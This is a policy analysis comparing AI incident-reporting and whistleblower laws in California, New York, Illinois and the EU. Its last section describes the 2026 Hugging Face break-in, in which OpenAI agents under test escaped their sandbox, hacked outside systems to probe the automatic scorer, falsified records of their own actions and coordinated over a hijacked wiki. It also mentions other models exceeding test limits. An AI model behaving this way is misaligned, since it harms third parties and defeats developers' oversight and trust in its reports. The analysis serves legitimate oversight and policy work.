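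- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

New York's bill would have required developers to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would probably have had to tell the state within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 requires no report of such a theft until someone dies or is injured. The New York requirement applied only if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of disaster, and a company could have argued that it was not. The bill therefore left companies some of the same discretion as SB 53's deception category, though over a much wider range of events. The 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one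 had occurred. Developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The bill also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a test much like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to models the public never saw. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply.

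Some accounts credit New York's bill with more than it contained. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists outside review and protection for employees who flag risks among the act's original provisions. The text that passed in June 2025 contains neither outside review nor employee protection. If earlier drafts included them, legislators removed them before that vote, not during their later talks with the governor.

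### What Governor Hochul changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a regular practice that lets the governor avoid a veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by following California's law.

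New York's talks nearly failed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and that it weakened the bill more than legislators could accept. She had wanted California's 15-day deadline and a requirement to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

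Her complaint had some basis. The June bill did not define an "unreasonable risk" or say what made a safeguard "appropriate", so a company could not have been sure it was complying. But the amendments mostly deleted the vague duties instead of making them specific. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The final text, a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) introduced in January, replaced "safety incident" with California's four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. It dropped the ban on risky deployments, the duty to keep repeatable test records and the provision for court orders. The fullest duties now apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California.

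Some of the changes made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Smaller frontier developers must now report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the state agrees to a different schedule. In California, the developer can choose its own reasonable schedule.

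New York also created a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. The office will receive the reports and can write rules. Large developers will fund it in proportional shares, and they must file a disclosure statement every two years to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns at least 5% of them, and publicly traded companies anyone who owns at least 50%. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will at least know which companies accept that the law covers them.

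The office's power to write rules could matter most. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including information about what happened after an incident. It cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, but it might be able to require separate reports on near misses. A developer could challenge such a rule in court, and nobody yet knows how far the power extends. In California, the same change would require a new bill.

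New York requires a company's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each required subject, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the company approaches it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that New York's law now shares key definitions with California's but other provisions are "a marked departure".

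### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It uses the same four categories of incident and New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Companies can also voluntarily report on models below the 10^26 threshold.

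From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Each developer must hire a third party with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and require that the documents be read on its premises. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

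The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The audit does partly cover incidents indirectly, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the company must follow its framework. So an auditor could find that a company had ignored its own procedure for detecting incidents.

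The audit also doesn't judge the quality of a framework, so a company that carefully follows a weak one should pass. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, although the law protects the confidentiality of any unredacted copy they obtain.

In May 2026 State Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill that would add yearly verification in New York (New York State Senate, 2026). It is stricter than the Illinois law in some ways. The verifier itself would publish the summary, and would check whether the company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. From 2029 companies could use only state-accredited verifiers.

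Illinois restricts the sharing of incident reports and internal-use summaries more than New York does. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include other states or other developers whose systems have the same weakness. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. New York's office may pass both reports and summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws.

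### The European Union's duty

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. The EU's AI Act requires them from providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

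These providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that causes a single death can qualify even if nobody lost control of the model.

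The Act sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show compliance, does. Signatories must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

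Under the EU's Code, developers must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws require only the first report and leave later ones optional. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, not only after deployment. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025.

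The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

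### Why lawyers call the EU duty uncertain

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, which is a product or set-up that uses a model. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for systems, and they did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. If an AI agent breaks into a company and copies its customer records without damaging any equipment, the developer may have nothing to report on a narrow reading.

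The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the definition, but neither binds the courts. The guidelines mention breaches "related to the model", which might mean only attacks on the model. The institute thinks attacks by the model count too, partly because the guidelines' examples include a model copying out its own weights. It argues that courts should interpret the duty according to its purpose, to keep regulators informed about systemic risk. A company's lawyers could reasonably prefer the literal definition until a court rules.

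The Act's rules generally apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, so an incident involving only models that stay inside a company might not count. It is also unclear whether near misses count. The Commission has drafted separate guidance on serious incidents, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that the draft covers high-risk AI systems and does not address the duty for general-purpose models.

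OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but did not report an earlier incident involving its agents. The institute suggests that the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Largest penalty | Audit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and model reports are public, incident reports are not; yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation | None | 1 January 2026 |
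| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same four kinds | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California; yearly report from 2028 and a public list of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same four kinds | As in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California; redacted audits are public; yearly report from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly from 2028 | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 2028 |
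| European Union, AI Act | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or rights breach; probably serious cyber breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Incident reports are confidential | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate models | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

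### Which differences matter to whom

For someone waiting for a warning shot, the most important part of a reporting law is which events it covers. New York's June 2025 bill would have required companies to tell officials about some escapes, thefts and failed controls before anyone was hurt. None of the three state laws reliably requires this, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if companies don't have to report the event. The reasonable-belief standard is more useful than the deadline because it stops a company from delaying its report until it has finished investigating. The EU duty, as the Commission reads it, is the most promising of the four for this purpose because it could cover a cyberattack that injured nobody.

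Confidentiality is another obstacle for anyone who expects visible failures to change public opinion, because all four regimes send individual incident reports to officials. The institute notes that the AI Act lets EU regulators share information with their American counterparts, so a US official might first hear about an American company's accident from EU regulators. It also finds that SB 53 only arguably allows California to share incident reports with other states, and doesn't authorise it to share the internal-use summaries.

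The newer state laws in Illinois and New York should be more useful to someone collecting evidence for future rules. Illinois's audits should make a year without incident reports easier to interpret, because an audit could show whether a company had looked for incidents properly, though not whether it had reported the ones it found. New York's office can ask for more information as officials learn what is missing, which is close to the gradual expansion that California's working group advised.

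Because the three states share a definition of an incident, companies can prepare one set of procedures and officials can compare reports across states. But the same few companies will report the same incidents to all three, so three yearly reports that each mention two incidents may describe only two in total. If the definition misses an important kind of failure, it misses it in all three states. Researchers could have compared two definitions, and seen how many useful warnings the narrower one missed, if New York had kept its June 2025 version.

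## What do whistleblower protections add?

All these reporting laws depend on the company to notice an incident, decide that it fits the definition and admit to it. Employees can report incidents that managers missed, dismissed as bugs or chose to hide. They can also warn about a danger before it causes an incident that the company would have to report.

Ordinary whistleblower law gives little protection to employees who warn about dangerous AI models, because it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and building or releasing such a model often breaks no law. California's general statute, for example, bars employers from punishing employees who tell a government agency or a manager about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal.

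### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, his exit paperwork included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to a Vox report that May, quoted in Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

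Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He later told The Cognitive Revolution that refusing had left him free to talk about the agreement, and that the public reaction surprised him.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Days later Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested he had, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released former staff from the ban on criticism. The law gave Kokotajlo little help, so it took press coverage to force this change. Staff still had to keep the company's information confidential, which became their next complaint.

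### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer still working at one of the companies. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

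The signers wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by withholding equity or other benefits they have earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
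3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. The signers accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once a company had an anonymous process, they should use it first. Until then, the signers wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

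### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 included parts of the first two principles but gave no right to go public. Its strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read this narrowly, to cover all or part of the safety team, or broadly, to cover anyone with some responsibility for information security. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

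The whistleblower part of the law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss, while the definition that triggers a company's own report requires death or injury. This detail favours the broader reading, so an engineer who guards the weights against theft has a good argument for being a covered employee.

A covered employee may report any violation of the law's disclosure rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

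The law also limits who can receive the report. An employee may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, or may use the state's whistleblower hotline. Journalists and independent safety organisations are not on the list. LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

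SB 53 bans contracts that prevent these reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But this part of the law does not stop a company from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it publicly.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. A person needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim, so someone who reports an honest hunch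 could lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new law.

An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The high standard matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. A court can issue a temporary order protecting the employee during the case, and must consider whether refusing one would frighten other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

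The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. LawAI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit for damages might. From 2027, the Attorney General must each year send the governor and the Legislature an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports.

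### One falsified test, two employees

Suppose a large frontier developer tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The score is above the danger threshold in the company's safety framework, and a manager changes it to a score below the threshold. The safety evaluator who ran the test notices, and so does a software engineer who maintains the results database but has no safety duties.

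If the company publishes the false score in its transparency report, it has probably broken SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The evaluator can report both the danger and the false statement. The engineer is probably not a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else. That law protects the engineer for reporting the false statement to a government agency, and LawAI thinks the same burden of proof applies if the company retaliates. The engineer may not get access to the anonymous channel, but is otherwise in a similar position to the evaluator.

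If both discover the altered score a month before the model's release, when the company has told nobody outside about the test, the evaluator can still report the danger. The engineer has the least protection at this stage, when a warning would be most useful, because protection requires reasonable cause to believe the company has broken a law, and it may not have broken one yet. Changing the score might already breach the company's safety framework, but that depends on what the framework promises, and the engineer may never have read it.

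| Who saw the altered score | Before the company makes any statement | After it publishes the false score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Can report the danger if it is catastrophic | Can report the danger and the false statement |
| Software engineer | Can report only a suspected breach of the framework or another law | Can report the false statement |
| Outside contractor | No protection | No protection |

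The size of the danger also matters. If the test concerned a weapon that could kill at most 20 people, the evaluator could not report it as a catastrophic risk. The company could probably publish the false score without breaking SB 53, because the law's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework.

### Who the late amendments left out

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors, but late amendments removed that protection, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI calls the lack of contractor coverage a particularly strong limitation, because AI companies often use contractors to evaluate models and search them for dangerous flaws. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that.

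Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin objected that the law excludes consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical incidents. She also called its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion unprecedented in whistleblower law. The Dodd-Frank Act sets no monetary minimum for protection against retaliation. SB 53 also allows companies to require private arbitration, which can keep disputes out of open court.

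LawAI partly defends the narrow scope because the people responsible for preventing critical incidents are also best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. Every employee can still report violations of SB 53, including false statements and incidents that the company failed to report. Luskin found the clause about other employees unclear, but its wording preserves this right.

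As the critics say, many employees therefore have no protection when they report a danger that breaks no law, though they do have some protection for other reports. LawAI's defence does not work for contractors, many of whom run the safety tests and so have the same expertise that is supposed to justify protecting the evaluator.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act lacked employee protection, and the amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 do not appear to have added it. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects warnings about a substantial danger to public health or safety, including serious harm to a single person. A contractor in New York who warns officials about a danger to one person may therefore be better protected than a California evaluator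 who warns about a danger to 40 people.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an anonymous online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who make such reports. It covers contractors, relatives who might suffer retaliation, and in some circumstances people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent. It does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a danger is more likely to be a breach in the EU than in California.

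The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay. Grassley's office says 22 whistleblower and AI groups supported the bill.

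The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They use the Hugging Face break-in to show why it is needed. If an employee had warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's model might escape its test environment, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. The federal law that already uses the "substantial and specific" standard covers only government employees.

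### Firings and lawsuits in 2026

Several people have accused AI companies of retaliation since SB 53 took effect. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her complaints and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Her concerns probably also fell outside SB 53's category of catastrophic risk.

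A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI sued the company in June, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The engineer, Devin Kim, says his efforts to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

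The most prominent dispute began around 1 October, when the press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They also said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

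The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the case shows a gap in SB 53. If the researchers did share information with an outside organisation, the law would not protect that disclosure, however serious the danger. The right-to-warn signers had asked for the option to make such disclosures. If OpenAI instead fired the researchers for telling managers about a catastrophic danger, the firings would be illegal. Once the researchers showed that their warnings had contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

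*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation that month, which included a warning about existential risk, spread widely online. People who resign can state their opinions freely, but they usually still have a duty to keep the supporting evidence confidential.

### Why both camps want it, and what companies fear

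Moderates want to check what companies disclose, and staff reports are one of the few ways to do that without an inspector. They also make a year without reported incidents more informative. In the earlier illustrative calculation, such a year lowered the moderate's 10% estimate that alignment methods were failing only to 9.3% if companies disclosed one incident in four. If staff reported half of the incidents that companies hid, and the moderate heard about those reports, it would lower the estimate to about 8.2%.

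Pessimists expect companies under competitive pressure to play down alarming results. Someone who saw the result can warn officials without the company's explanation attached. This helps only when a person has noticed the problem, so it does not protect against a model that deceives everyone at the company. As AI systems take over more of a company's research, fewer employees may see any given experiment.

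Companies have reasons to fear a broad right to disclose. A leaked safety test could reveal trade secrets to competitors or help attackers get past safeguards. An employee who sees only part of a project could raise a false alarm, and the company might be unable to rebut it without publishing more secrets. SB 53 addresses these worries by limiting who can receive reports, requiring reasonable cause and exempting covered employees' reports from the public records law. Officials must also consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on.

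These limits leave the employee dependent on the official who receives the report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In the example of the falsified test, the evaluator could lawfully warn the Attorney General a month before the model came out, but the Attorney General might have no power to delay the release.

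## Did the reporting laws cover the AI break-ins of 2026?

California's SB 53 was the only state reporting law for frontier AI in force when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. State officials later concluded that it had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. They were almost certainly right about three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident, but the fourth, which covers deception, is debatable. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in 2027, use the same categories, so they would have left the same doubt.

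### The break-ins

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a small part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July.

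Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert two days later led OpenAI to the agents, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

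OpenAI said at first that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not help them.

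Other companies then looked at their own tests. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests in which the company had accidentally left internet access available. In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company during a cybersecurity test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of its tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It found no evidence that these actions caused harm outside the tests.

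### Three categories that need a victim

SB 53's first category is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. No public account of the Hugging Face attack mentions stolen weights, and nobody died or was injured.

The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack met part of the law's definition because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Hugging Face only lost control of some data and credentials for a few days.

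The third category is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. OpenAI did not control its agents while they were inside Hugging Face, but the law does not count this unless somebody gets hurt. It also would not have counted if the same agents had copied a hospital's patient records without disrupting anyone's treatment.

### Was it deception?

The deception category requires no injury or damage, but an incident must meet all of its several conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July, when little evidence was public.

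The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so by getting around OpenAI's restrictions and trying to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might also have simply used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

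The investigators' August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, supplied some of the missing evidence. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and that more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs. The attempts the investigators saw were all trial runs that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer.

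The answer may therefore depend on whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. A regulator could reasonably say that it does, because the scorer was OpenAI's and OpenAI would rely on the transcripts to see what its models had done. A company's lawyer could cite the finding about motives to argue that it doesn't.

The second part excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to elicit deception, which fits the wording better. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, so on their reading OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion.

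The incident must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. An attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. But OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

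The wording also leaves unclear what the risk must have increased from. If the baseline is the developer's previous estimate, the attack probably qualifies, because it showed that the risk was higher than OpenAI had assumed. If the baseline is the actual risk before the attack, it probably doesn't, because the agents were no more capable on the day of the attack than on the day before.

Arnold and Llerena object to making companies determine whether an incident involved deception, or whether it shows a greater danger, before they report it. A company often cannot tell until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to help officials find out.

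SB 53 may not have covered the main model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that public data does not confirm whether this model's training passed that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%.

The August evidence makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July, but OpenAI still had a respectable argument that it owed no report. The state would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than the few details SB 53 requires.

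### The state's answer and Wiener's

The state Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence about falsified records. The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

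Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. This is plausible because SB 1047's duties began before training, so they could have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the bill had the same computation threshold as SB 53, which would have raised the same doubt about the internal model. Wiener was also running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI.

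Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have let the state start earlier on mandatory audits and on a duty to prevent losses of control. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

### OpenAI's notice to Europe

OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains why the EU reporting duty plausibly applied, and why it might not apply next time. The internal model probably could not have triggered the duty alone, because it was never on the EU market. But the Act also covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, and GPT-5.6 Sol went on the market while the attack was under way. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, a proper report had to cover the internal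 model too. The duty may therefore have depended on Sol, which was responsible for about a twentieth of the activity.

In a separate incident in May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report.

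OpenAI did file an EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

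### How the facts came out

The public first learned of the July attack from its victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice, so OpenAI might eventually have found the break-in without help, but no state law would clearly have required it to tell anyone. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED points out that a company whose AI does the hacking has no equivalent duty to tell the public.

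OpenAI then released information in stages. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI staff described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. In a 37-page report on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that it had missed early signals. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. The report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

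METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, which Greenblatt called "an excellent precedent". They counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. METR and Redwood took no payment.

But the agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failure extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed it. Calvin said their report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation, which is where an accident investigator would normally start.

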